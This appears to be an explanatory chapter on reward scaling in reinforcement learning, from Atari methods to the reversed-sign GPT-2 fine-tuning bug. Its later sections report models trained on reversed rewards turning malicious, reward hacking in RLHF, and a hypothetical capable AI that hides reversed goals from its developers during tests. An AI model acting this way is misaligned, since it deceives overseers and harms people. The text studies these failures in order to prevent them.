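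## Atari games: one learning algorithm, very different score sizes

Multiplying every reward by a constant causes a different problem from adding a constant. Researchers encountered this problem when they tried to use one learning algorithm to play many video games. Their standard test is a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, in which the reward at each step is the change in the score. In Pong, every reward is between −1 and 1, but eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points.

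Dividing all the scores in a game by 1,000 would not change the best policy, but it can determine whether an algorithm with a fixed learning rate ever finds that policy.

### Why gradient descent depends on scale

Training a value network moves each parameter against the gradient of half the squared error between the network's prediction and a target $y$. If the prediction is itself a parameter $\theta$, as in a table of estimates, every update with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the error by $1-\alpha$, whether the target is 1 or 1,000, so scale does no harm.

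A network has several layers, so its output contains products of parameters. The simplest example is a prediction of $\theta^2$, as if two layers shared one weight. The update is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 2\alpha\,\theta\,(\theta^2 - y).$$

Training starts at $\theta = 0.5$, where the prediction is 0.25, with a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$. With a target of 1, the prediction comes within 1% of the target after 13 steps. With a target of 1,000, it jumps to about 10,100 after one step and 33 billion after two. Close to a target $y$, each step multiplies the error by roughly $1 - 4\alpha y$, so learning is stable only if $\alpha$ is below $1/(2y)$. For a target of 1,000, that limit is 0.0005. A learning rate of 0.0004 is stable for that target, but with it the prediction needs about 3,600 steps to come within 1% of a target of 1.

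Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that the same thing happens in a full-sized network. Updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the targets, which is appropriate because its weights must grow too. Updates to the earlier layers contain the error multiplied by the last layer's weights. Both factors grow with the targets, so doubling the rewards quadruples the updates to the earlier layers.

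Adam, a very common optimiser, offsets much of this. It changes each parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the parameter's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all gradients become 1,000 times larger, so do $m$ and $\sqrt v$, and the step hardly changes. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, measured this on 12 Atari games. Large losses produced updates of about the same size, but losses below about 1 produced smaller ones, because $\epsilon$ was no longer negligible. When they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, their agent played about as badly as a random one at every learning rate they tried.

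Adam has limits, though. In the example, $\theta$ has to reach 31.6 to predict 1,000, and if Adam moves it by about 0.1 per step, that takes about 300 steps instead of 5. One very large reward also keeps $v$ high for many updates, during which ordinary rewards have little effect. Finally, Adam cannot balance several tasks within one network, because it uses only the sum of their gradients, and the task with the largest rewards dominates that sum.

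### Clipping the rewards

DQN, which DeepMind researchers published in 2015, learned many Atari games with the same learning settings. It did this by clipping rewards, so that any reward above 1 became 1 and any below −1 became −1. It also clipped the temporal-difference errors to the same range.

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 can change which policy is best, because it doesn't scale all rewards by the same factor. Suppose an agent has time to collect either ten items worth 1 point each or one item worth 100. The true returns are 10 and 100, but the clipped returns are 10 and 1, so an agent maximising clipped return would take the ten small items. Clipping also shrinks large losses. An action that gains 1 point twice and then loses 1,000 has a true return of −998 but a clipped return of +1.

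If every reward is 0 or at least 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises the number of rewards and ignores their size. In Ms. Pac-Man, it gets the same reward for eating a ghost, worth at least 100 points, as for eating a pellet worth 25. In Bowling, it gets the same reward for a strike as for knocking down a single pin. Clipping still worked well, because in many Atari games a player who scores often also gets a high score.

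Returns still differ widely between games after clipping, because a game that gives a reward every few steps has far larger returns than one that gives a reward once a minute.

### Pop-Art: rescaling the targets

Pop-Art, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed as a replacement, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the network's targets. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets $Y$, and the network learns to predict $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$. The value of a state is then

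$$v(s) = \sigma\,\big(w\cdot h(s) + b\big) + \mu,$$

where $h(s)$ is the output of the earlier layers, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and bias of the last layer.

Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, this formula would change the value of every state, including those the network had already learned correctly. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

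Suppose $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and for some state $s$, $w\cdot h(s) = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, so the value is 2. A run of large rewards then moves $\mu$ to 5 and $\sigma$ to 10. Pop-Art rescales $w$ so that $w\cdot h(s)$ becomes 0.15, and sets $b$ to −0.45. The normalised output becomes −0.3, and the value is still $10 \times (-0.3) + 5 = 2$.

Pop-Art updates its running statistics with the new target, at a rate $\beta$, before it takes a gradient step. The normalised target therefore never exceeds $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ in size, which is about 100 for $\beta = 0.0001$, however large the reward.

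To test Pop-Art, they trained a separate double DQN on each of the 57 games with clipped rewards, with raw rewards, and with raw rewards and Pop-Art. For each treatment, they measured the median gradient size in each game and found the range that covered 95% of the games. With raw rewards, that range was more than six orders of magnitude, so any learning rate would be far too high for some games or far too low for others. Clipping reduced it to almost four orders of magnitude. With Pop-Art, the range was roughly 1 to 20.

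Pop-Art had a mixed effect on scores, doing at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference, relative to the gap between random and human play, was only +0.4%, while the mean was +34%, so a few games must account for most of the gain. Scores rose sharply in Centipede and Gopher, and went from below 50% of the human level to near it in Frostbite. The agent also learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.

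Scores fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. Time Pilot shows how an agent with the true rewards can do worse. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which brings many points and starts the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership, shot at everything else, and scored more in the long run because its strategy was safer. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so they gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping happened to compensate for this short horizon.

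### One network for all 57 games

Scale matters more when a single network has to learn every game at once. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained such a network with IMPALA, a policy-gradient method that collects experience from many copies of the games in parallel. In their Pop-Art version, the value function has one output per game, each with its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$. All games share one policy, which has to identify the current game from the screen.

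The table gives the median score over the 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is the human level.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

(The paper's running text gives 101% instead of 107.0%.) An automatic search tuned the learning settings of all these agents during training, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the 0.3%. Pop-Art also nearly doubled the score when rewards were clipped, which fits the point that clipping does not remove differences in how often rewards arrive.

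In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained a separate agent for each game and compared raw rewards, clipping and Pop-Art. They used A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline. Raw rewards did very poorly, even with an optimiser similar to Adam and a limit on the size of gradients. Pop-Art did much better, and clipping did best overall, although the clipped agent got stuck on poor policies in some games, such as Centipede. They suspect that counting rewards is a good strategy in many Atari games, in which case part of clipping's success would be unrelated to scale.

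### Compressing large values

A third remedy keeps the raw rewards but has the network predict a compressed version of each value. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version that Pohlen and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses the function

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\big) + \epsilon x,$$

with a small $\epsilon$ such as 0.001. The agent converts its compressed estimate for the next state back to the original scale, discounts it, adds the reward, and compresses the result:

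$$\tilde Q(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[h\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}(\tilde Q(s',a'))\big) - \tilde Q(s,a)\Big].$$

DreamerV3, an agent from Hafner and colleagues that learns a model of its environment, uses a logarithm called symlog:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1).$$

The table shows what clipping and the two functions do to positive numbers. Negative numbers give the same results with a minus sign.

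| Original | Clipping | Square root | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.15 | 4.62 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 31.6 | 6.91 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 109 | 9.21 |

Both functions preserve the order of numbers, so a strike in Bowling is still worth more than a single pin. Symlog compresses large numbers much more than the square root does. Neither helps with very small numbers, because symlog leaves them almost unchanged and the square root halves them.

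Compression can also distort choices between gambles. Suppose one action brings 0 or 100 with equal probability and another always brings 40. A network that minimises squared error on the compressed scale learns the average of the compressed outcomes. This average converts back to about 30 with the square root and about 9 with symlog, so the agent would prefer the certain 40 to a gamble that averages 50. Later versions of DreamerV3 avoid this by predicting probabilities for a set of possible values and averaging those values on the original scale.

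The proof that the compressed update converges depends on how steep $h$ and its inverse can be. It does not apply to the logarithm, whose inverse becomes steeper without limit. For the square root, the term $\epsilon x$ limits the steepness, but with $\epsilon = 0.001$ the proof covers only discount factors below about 0.002. Atari agents use much higher discount factors, and the evidence that the update works there is experimental. Pohlen and colleagues found that it did significantly better than Pop-Art on Atari, and several later agents adopted it.

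Rewards can also differ greatly within a single game. To study this, Dann and Thangarajah built a game that starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger, once the player has scored 10 points. Pop-Art made little progress beyond Pong, probably because $\sigma$ becomes so large once the agent reaches Atlantis that the errors from Pong shrink almost to zero, and the agent forgets the skills it needs to get there. When Dann and Thangarajah scaled down the Atlantis rewards, Pop-Art learned reliably with rewards about 10 times larger than Pong's, and square-root compression did so with rewards about 100 times larger.

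Their own method, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into bands of width 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and records the fraction of each band that the reward fills. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two bands and 87.5% of the third, which gives $(1, 1, 0.875, 0, \ldots)$. The network learns a separate value for each band, multiplies each value by its band's width and adds the results. No entry exceeds 1 in size, so a large reward cannot dominate learning at the expense of small ones. In a version of Pong where rewards double with each point the player has scored, up to about a million, Spectral DQN learned to beat the computer player, while Pop-Art and compression essentially failed. On six ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat both in three and lost to compression in one.

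### Skiing: a large penalty at every step

In return-based scaling, the method of Schaul and colleagues, the agent divides each temporal-difference error by a number $\sigma$ that depends only on the rewards, returns and discounts it has seen:

$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(R) + \operatorname{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2].$$

Here $\gamma$ varies because it counts as zero on the last step of an episode. The second term covers a case that simpler methods miss, such as a reward of 5 on each of 100 steps. The standard deviation of those rewards is zero, so dividing by it would not work. With no discounting before the last step, the formula gives a $\sigma$ of about 29, which reflects the large returns the network has to learn.

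Average losses ranged from below 0.01 to above 10,000 across the 57 games, and the method brought them all into a narrow range. This made no meaningful difference to the scores of an ordinary agent trained with Adam, but it helped greatly when one network learned ten value functions at once, using five discount factors, each with both clipped and raw rewards.

Unlike Pop-Art, return-based scaling uses statistics from the whole of training. This matters in Asterix, where the score counter resets at a million and the agent receives a single reward of −1,000,000. After these resets, Pop-Art's running statistics jumped and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed, while return-based scaling remained stable.

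Skiing is difficult in another way, because the agent receives a large negative reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward of −5 per step would give a value of about −1,670 over a long episode. The network's estimates started near zero, and it needed up to 500 million frames before its average value estimate was accurate.

The sign and the size of the rewards both contribute to this delay. Because the rewards are negative, zero is an optimistic starting value, as in the mazes, but in Skiing it is so far above the true values that the network first has to lower its estimates by a huge amount. If all the rewards were much smaller, zero would be close to the true values. If they were large and positive, the network would have to raise its estimates just as far, and the agent would also gain by taking longer to finish. Clipping the rewards doesn't solve the problem. If every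 reward is below −1, clipping makes them all −1, so the return depends only on the number of steps.

Schaul and colleagues set the bias of the network's last layer to the average return before training. Unlike removing a constant offset from the rewards, this does not change the task. In preliminary tests with three runs per setting, the agent passed the human level after 2 billion frames. Agent57, an earlier agent that used compression, needed 78 billion.

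### Normalising returns with running statistics

Policy-gradient methods often standardise returns, replacing $G$ with $(G-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns in a batch or of recent returns. Developers of reasoning models do something similar within a group of answers to one question. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that standardising within a batch exactly cancels any positive factor applied to the rewards. If every reward is $k$ times larger, so are $G-\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the update stays the same. The paper also proves that adding a constant to every reward leaves the update unchanged, provided every return sums the same number of rewards.

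Dividing returns by their standard deviation $\sigma$ doesn't help when returns within a batch differ greatly. If nine returns lie between 0 and 2 and the tenth is 1,000, $\sigma$ is about 300, and the difference between a return of 0 and one of 2 shrinks to less than 0.01. Running statistics also lag behind when the policy improves and its returns grow.

Xia and Li (2025), in *K-Score*, a workshop paper posted online in April 2026, address this lag with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter keeps an estimate $x$ of the current average return and a variance $P$ that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. After each return it moves $x$ by

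$$\frac{P+Q}{P+Q+R}\,(G-x),$$

where $Q$ is how much the true average is likely to drift between returns and $R$ is how noisy each return is, both as variances. The policy update then uses $(G-x)/\sqrt{P}$. With PPO, this cut the number of episodes needed to reach a target score from 306 to 77 in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and from 991 to 750 in Lunar Lander.

With K-Score, however, the size of the normalised returns still depends on the scale of the rewards. In the basic version, $P$ depends only on $Q$ and $R$, which Xia and Li set by hand. With $Q = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the best of the five settings they compared on CartPole, the divisor settles at about 0.31 whatever the size of the returns, so multiplying the rewards by 100 also multiplies the normalised returns by 100. Some of the faster learning could come from larger updates, since the usual method divides by the standard deviation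 of the returns, which in CartPole can be far above 0.31. A second version estimates $R$ from the data. In that version, $P$ grows roughly with $\sqrt{QR}$, so multiplying the rewards by 100 still makes the normalised returns about 10 times larger. Xia and Li did not test either version with rescaled rewards.

### A learning rule discovered by a computer

The widest direct test of reward scale is from September 2026 and concerns Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search. Disco103 uses a neural network, instead of a hand-written update formula, to determine how the agent learns from its experience. The network has a memory that lasts from one update to the next. The agent's value estimates use square-root compression.

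In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied all rewards by factors between 0.001 and 1,000 and ran each setting 12 times. The main task was Catch, a tiny game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, and CatchLong has longer episodes. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

| Rewards multiplied by | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
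|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco103, Catch | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disco103 without memory, Catch | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Disco103, CatchLong | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A2C, Catch | 0.01 | – | – | 0.99 | – | – | 0.00 |
| A2C with Pop-Art, Catch | 0.01 | – | – | 0.97 | – | – | 1.00 |

Disco103 handled large rewards in both tasks, even when Luo reset the rule's memory to zero after every update. Small rewards were harder, and on Catch the rule succeeded with them only when it kept its memory. Freezing the running averages that the rule uses for normalisation also made it fail when rewards were multiplied by 0.001 or 0.01. The result at 0.001 is less certain than the others, because a second set of 12 runs on different hardware scored only 0.68.

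Pop-Art solved A2C's problem with large rewards but not with small ones, which is surprising because it should handle both. One possible reason is that $\sigma$ adapts too slowly. If the running variance started at 1, as in the original Pop-Art algorithm, it would have taken about 1,400 of the 2,000 updates to fall to the level of rewards of 0.001. Until then, A2C's fixed bonus for random actions would have outweighed the very weak learning signal.

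On a miniature version of Breakout, Disco103 kept at least 80% of its normal performance when rewards were multiplied by every factor from 0.01 to 100. On a miniature version of Freeway, it did so only for factors from 1 to 100. Luo also tried the full Atari version of Pong, but none of the 30 runs learned to play, so Disco103's insensitivity to reward scale is untested on full Atari games.

Of these methods, only standardising returns within a batch cancels a common factor of any size. Pop-Art and return-based scaling have each worked across the 57 Atari games, but in a shared network they need separate statistics for each task. An agent that isn't told which game it is playing has no such statistics to use. *ARROW* (2026) describes such an agent, which learns a series of Atari games without labels. During development it did worse on games with smaller rewards, so *ARROW* went back to scaling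 each game's rewards by hand, with factors from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing.

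## The GPT-2 model trained with the reward's sign reversed

Atari games have built-in rewards, but there is no built-in reward for writing a cheerful sentence. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI therefore trained one network to produce a reward and a second to maximise it. They used GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. In one task, the model had to continue a short book excerpt for 24 tokens in a positive, happy tone.

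Labellers saw four continuations of the same excerpt and picked the best. The reward model, a copy of GPT-2 with a new output layer, learned to predict their choices. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for continuation $y$ of excerpt $x$, it predicts that a labeller will pick $y_b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}},$$

and training makes the choices that labellers really made as probable as possible. (The paper's formula for the loss, as printed, lacks the minus sign that would make it something to minimise.)

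Adding 5 to all four scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the labellers' choices cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues set it by normalising the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over text from the original model, so a score of −1 is one standard deviation below that model's average. They relied on this scale when they gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in roughly the right place.

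They then used PPO to train another copy of GPT-2, the policy, to write continuations with high scores. Let $\rho(y\mid x)$ be the probability of a continuation under the original model, which serves as the reference, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ its probability under the policy. The policy's total reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

The second term is the KL penalty. If a continuation is 100 times as likely under the policy $\pi$ as under the original model $\rho$, the logarithm of that ratio is 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.46. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

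A policy trained without the penalty against an automatic sentiment classifier wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. With the penalty, 5,000 human comparisons were enough for good results. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, OpenAI's 2019 post about the work, reports that labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

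A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, and the model trained while the researchers were asleep. By the end of training, it wrote fluent, sexually explicit text in response to any excerpt, however innocuous. It settled on this kind of text because the researchers had instructed labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and never to choose it even if its tone was positive. Such text therefore had the lowest learned rewards, which became the highest when the sign was reversed.

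### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single excerpt, the policy's objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right].$$

To find its maximum, define a new set of probabilities,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes them add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective leaves

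$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. *FlipGuard* (2024) traces this result to a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal and to several later papers.

Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies both $\rho(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and $Z$ by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the constant cancels, even if it differs from one excerpt to another. Multiplying the scores by $k$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $k$, since both turn the exponent into $kr(y)/\beta$. Negating the scores gives probabilities proportional to $\rho(y)e^{-r(y)/\beta}$. The policy then favours the worst-rated text that is still fluent, because the factor $\rho(y)$ keeps the probability low for text the original model was unlikely to write.

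Suppose there are only three possible continuations, with invented numbers and $\beta = 1$. The last four columns give the optimal probabilities.

| Continuation | Reference probability | Score | Normal | 5 added | Scores doubled | Scores negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 0.9 | 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.97% | 31% |
| Explicit sentence | 0.1 | −2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.03% | 69% |
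| Gibberish | $10^{-12}$ | −3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for gibberish are rounded. Gibberish has the lowest score, so negating the scores would make it the best choice if there were no KL penalty. With the penalty, negation multiplies gibberish's weight by only $e^3$, about 20, which is far too little to offset its starting probability of one in a trillion. Doubling the negated scores raises the explicit sentence to 98%. Multiplying them by 30 instead raises gibberish to 99%, because the penalty is then too weak to keep the text fluent.

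One reason to normalise the learned reward is that a fixed $\beta$ has a definite meaning only if the scores have a known spread. Ziegler and colleagues used fixed values when they trained GPT-2 to summarise, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the sentiment task, they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near 10 nats. A KL target like this removes the effect of reward scale on the optimal policy, because if the scores were ten times larger, $\beta$ would also have to be ten times larger to meet the target.

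A divergence of 10 allows a large change. If a policy writes only one kind of text but keeps the original model's relative probabilities within that kind, its divergence is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the original model writes that kind of text. At a divergence of 10, the policy could always write a kind of text that the original produces about once in 22,000 attempts.

The formula gives the optimum, which training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues trained a smaller version of GPT-2 with a known reward and found a significant gap between the trained model and the optimum after 2 million continuations, the number they used in their main experiments. More training largely closed the gap.

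Soft actor-critic and other entropy-regularised methods involve the same trade-off. Their bonus for random actions, which made the choice between routes A and B depend on reward scale, is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference policy that gives every action the same probability. The bonus's weight $\tau$, called the temperature, corresponds to $\beta$, so multiplying all rewards by $k$ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\tau$ by $k$. If a designer switches from metres to centimetres when measuring a robot's progress, the rewards become 100 times larger and the robot will act much less randomly, unless the designer also multiplies $\tau$ by 100.

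### Four combinations of signs

The paper's explanation of the bug is puzzling if taken literally. According to the paper, reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the KL penalty, so training optimised for negative sentiment while keeping the text close to natural language. But reversing the KL penalty should have rewarded the model for moving away from natural language.

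The table shows what each combination of signs does in the example with three continuations.

| Learned reward | KL term | Objective | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Penalty | $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Cheerful sentence, 99% |
| Reversed | Penalty | $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Explicit sentence, 69% |
| Normal | Bonus | $r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Gibberish, 100% |
| Reversed | Bonus | $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Gibberish, 100% |

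When the KL term is a bonus, spreading probability over several outputs only lowers the objective. The best policy therefore always writes the same continuation, the one with the highest value of

$$\pm r(y) + \beta\log\frac{1}{\rho(y)}.$$

The second term is 0.1 for the cheerful sentence, 2.3 for the explicit one and 27.6 for gibberish, so the scores hardly matter, whatever their sign.

In the real model the imbalance would be greater. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{113}$ strings of 24 tokens. The least likely of them must have a $\log(1/\rho)$ of at least 260, which with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a bonus of at least 26, while the learned reward has a standard deviation of 1 over ordinary text. Automatic adjustment of $\beta$ would increase the imbalance, because it raises $\beta$ whenever the divergence is above its target, and with the sign reversed a higher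 $\beta$ means a larger bonus for drifting further.

Only a reversed reward with a working KL penalty fits the fluent, explicit text that the model wrote. The likeliest explanation, which is an inference from the paper's short account, is that the KL term changed sign twice. "The reward" can mean the total reward $R$, which already contains the KL penalty. Reversing $R$ alone gives the last row of the table, and incoherent text is indeed what the paper says would usually happen. If the bug also reversed the KL term inside $R$, the two reversals of that term cancel:

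$$-\left(r + \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}\right) = -r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}.$$

Swapping the labels for preferred and rejected text in the training data is a simpler mistake that has the same result without a coincidence. The reward model learns roughly $-r$, but the code for the KL penalty is unaffected, so the policy learns to produce fluent text of the kind people rejected.

### Why nobody stopped the run

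The agent was as competent at the reversed goal as it would have been at the intended one, as with negated rewards in a plain reinforcement learning task. GPT-2 could already write fluently before this training. The reward model could detect what labellers disliked, and PPO raised the reversed score just as it would have raised the correct one. If any of these parts had worked badly, the output would have been less objectionable. Ziegler and colleagues call the output "maximally bad", which is fair when judged by the labellers' instructions.

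The labellers may have unknowingly made things worse. In some experiments, they judged the policy's latest outputs during training, and the researchers periodically retrained the reward model on these judgements. The paper suggests that a labeller could have stopped the faulty run, which implies that labellers were seeing its outputs. If so, each low rating for explicit text helped the reward model identify such text, and so helped the policy learn to produce it, because the reversed reward favoured it.

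The usual training curves can look normal when the reward's sign is reversed. The policy is maximising $-r$, so a graph of that quantity rises, and the KL divergence stays near its target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a loss with the wrong sign among the common bugs in policy-gradient code, with the symptom that the policy gets worse while the loss falls. A graph of the original $r$ would have shown the GPT-2 model getting worse, but a person or a program would have had to check it.

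Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which assembly-line workers can pull to stop production. It would have let any labeller halt the training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an automatic version. Its training program stores every output with a breakdown of its score, and stops if the outputs lose variety, if they grow to more than twice their normal length, or if any part of the reward reaches its maximum suspiciously early. The last condition might have caught the GPT-2 bug, since the model quickly learned to write only explicit text.

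A pilot run in the same project had a less obvious error. The code that calculated the reward never received one of its inputs, so it scored that part of the reward as zero without raising an error. The program now won't start if the data lacks that input. A similar check for sign errors would score a few obviously good or bad texts with the complete reward code and confirm that the good ones score higher. This would catch many sign errors, but not a wrong sign in the policy's loss, which is calculated after the reward.

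Errors subtler than a reversed reward can last much longer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a bug in TRL, a software library for training language models. Under one setting, the code corrected the KL term with a single average over the whole answer instead of a separate factor for each token. Loss and reward curves looked normal. A contributor found the mistake by comparing pieces of code, and nobody knows how many training runs it affected.

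### Deliberate reversals

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) have since reversed rewards on purpose. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and compared it with models trained to be accurate. The training covered one area at a time: computer code, health, law or car maintenance. They then asked the models 44 questions on other subjects, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

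The models trained to be inaccurate gave such answers more often as training went on. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training. Some of the models also adopted a new character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Wang and colleagues point out that a reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a set of example answers. They suggest that the model may already contain a general representation of bad behaviour, which even this limited signal can activate.

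The reversed reward applied to everything GPT-2 wrote, and the model wrote what that reward favoured. Reversing the reward for o3-mini in one area also changed its behaviour in others, where no grader had rewarded anything bad. The o3-mini models also became less coherent later in training, so Wang and colleagues tested each one at the latest point where under 5% of its answers were incoherent.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tests the effect of swapped labels. Its reward models learned from 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful answer was labelled "chosen". A different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, to make sure that the reward models hadn't just learned one writer's style. The reversal affected ordinary language models fine-tuned on the same 1,000 pairs far less than it affected the reward models. Developers looking for swapped labels should therefore test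 the reward model directly.

A reward can also have the wrong sign for only some answers. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and an answer deserves a score of 0.4, but an imperfect reward model gives it 0.6. Its advantage is then positive when it should be negative, so the update makes a poor answer more likely. Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that such errors often cause reward hacking, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. For each answer, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would flip the sign of the advantage, and they give less weight to answers for which a small change is enough. On two standard benchmarks, this method reduced reward hacking and beat the alternatives in most cases. The results fit their assumption,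 but giving less weight to doubtful scores could also help for other reasons.

### Sign errors in far more capable systems

Two years before OpenAI reported the bug, Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, considered a similar error in a hypothetical AI powerful enough to reshape the world. If its designers managed to write down everything humans value as a function $V$, a single wrong sign would make the AI maximise $-V$ instead. Yudkowsky expects most mistakes in designing such an AI to kill everyone, because most simple goals leave no place for people. An AI that maximised $-V$ could do worse, because it would seek out whatever people most want to avoid.

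One possible safeguard is to add a decoy, so that the AI maximises $V + W$, where $W$ gives an enormous penalty to something harmless, such as a certain string of characters written on paper. If the sign of the whole sum flips, the AI covers the universe with pieces of paper. Yudkowsky doubts that this would work, because an AI able to redesign itself would see that the string is a problem only because $W$ mentions it, and would leave $W$ out of its successor. The GPT-2 bug suggests another weakness, because it probably reversed one term of the objective but not the other. If only $V$ changed sign, the AI would maximise $-V + W$, and the decoy would give no protection.

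Yudkowsky's preferred answer is to avoid giving early systems a full description of human values. For example, labellers could use the same label for every outcome as bad as death or worse, so the system never learns which of them is worst. The instructions for the GPT-2 labellers did nearly the opposite by singling out one kind of text as especially bad.

A catastrophe of this kind seems unlikely for several reasons. A system that learned a reversed goal from the start would behave badly while it was still too weak to do much damage or hide the problem, and its developers would switch it off. The worst outcomes also require nearly everything except the sign to be right. An AI with a poor model of human values wouldn't know what people most want to avoid, and a sign error in some other part of its code would more likely make it useless. Finally, programmers know about sign errors and can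 easily test for them.

The argument from early weakness is less convincing for language models, because they are already capable when reinforcement learning begins. GPT-2 could already write, so it did not have to learn that before it could produce offensive text. It was harmless, though, and anyone who read a few samples would have seen the problem at once. A more capable model might predict that its developers would object to its new behaviour and hide it during tests, but it would have to be able to do this before the reversed training had visibly changed it.

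Tests before release cannot catch an error that arises afterwards. A system that keeps learning from live data could start to minimise what it used to maximise if someone changes the meaning of a database field. Some people think even a one-in-a-million chance that such an error leads to an outcome worse than extinction is too high, especially when better checks take so little effort.

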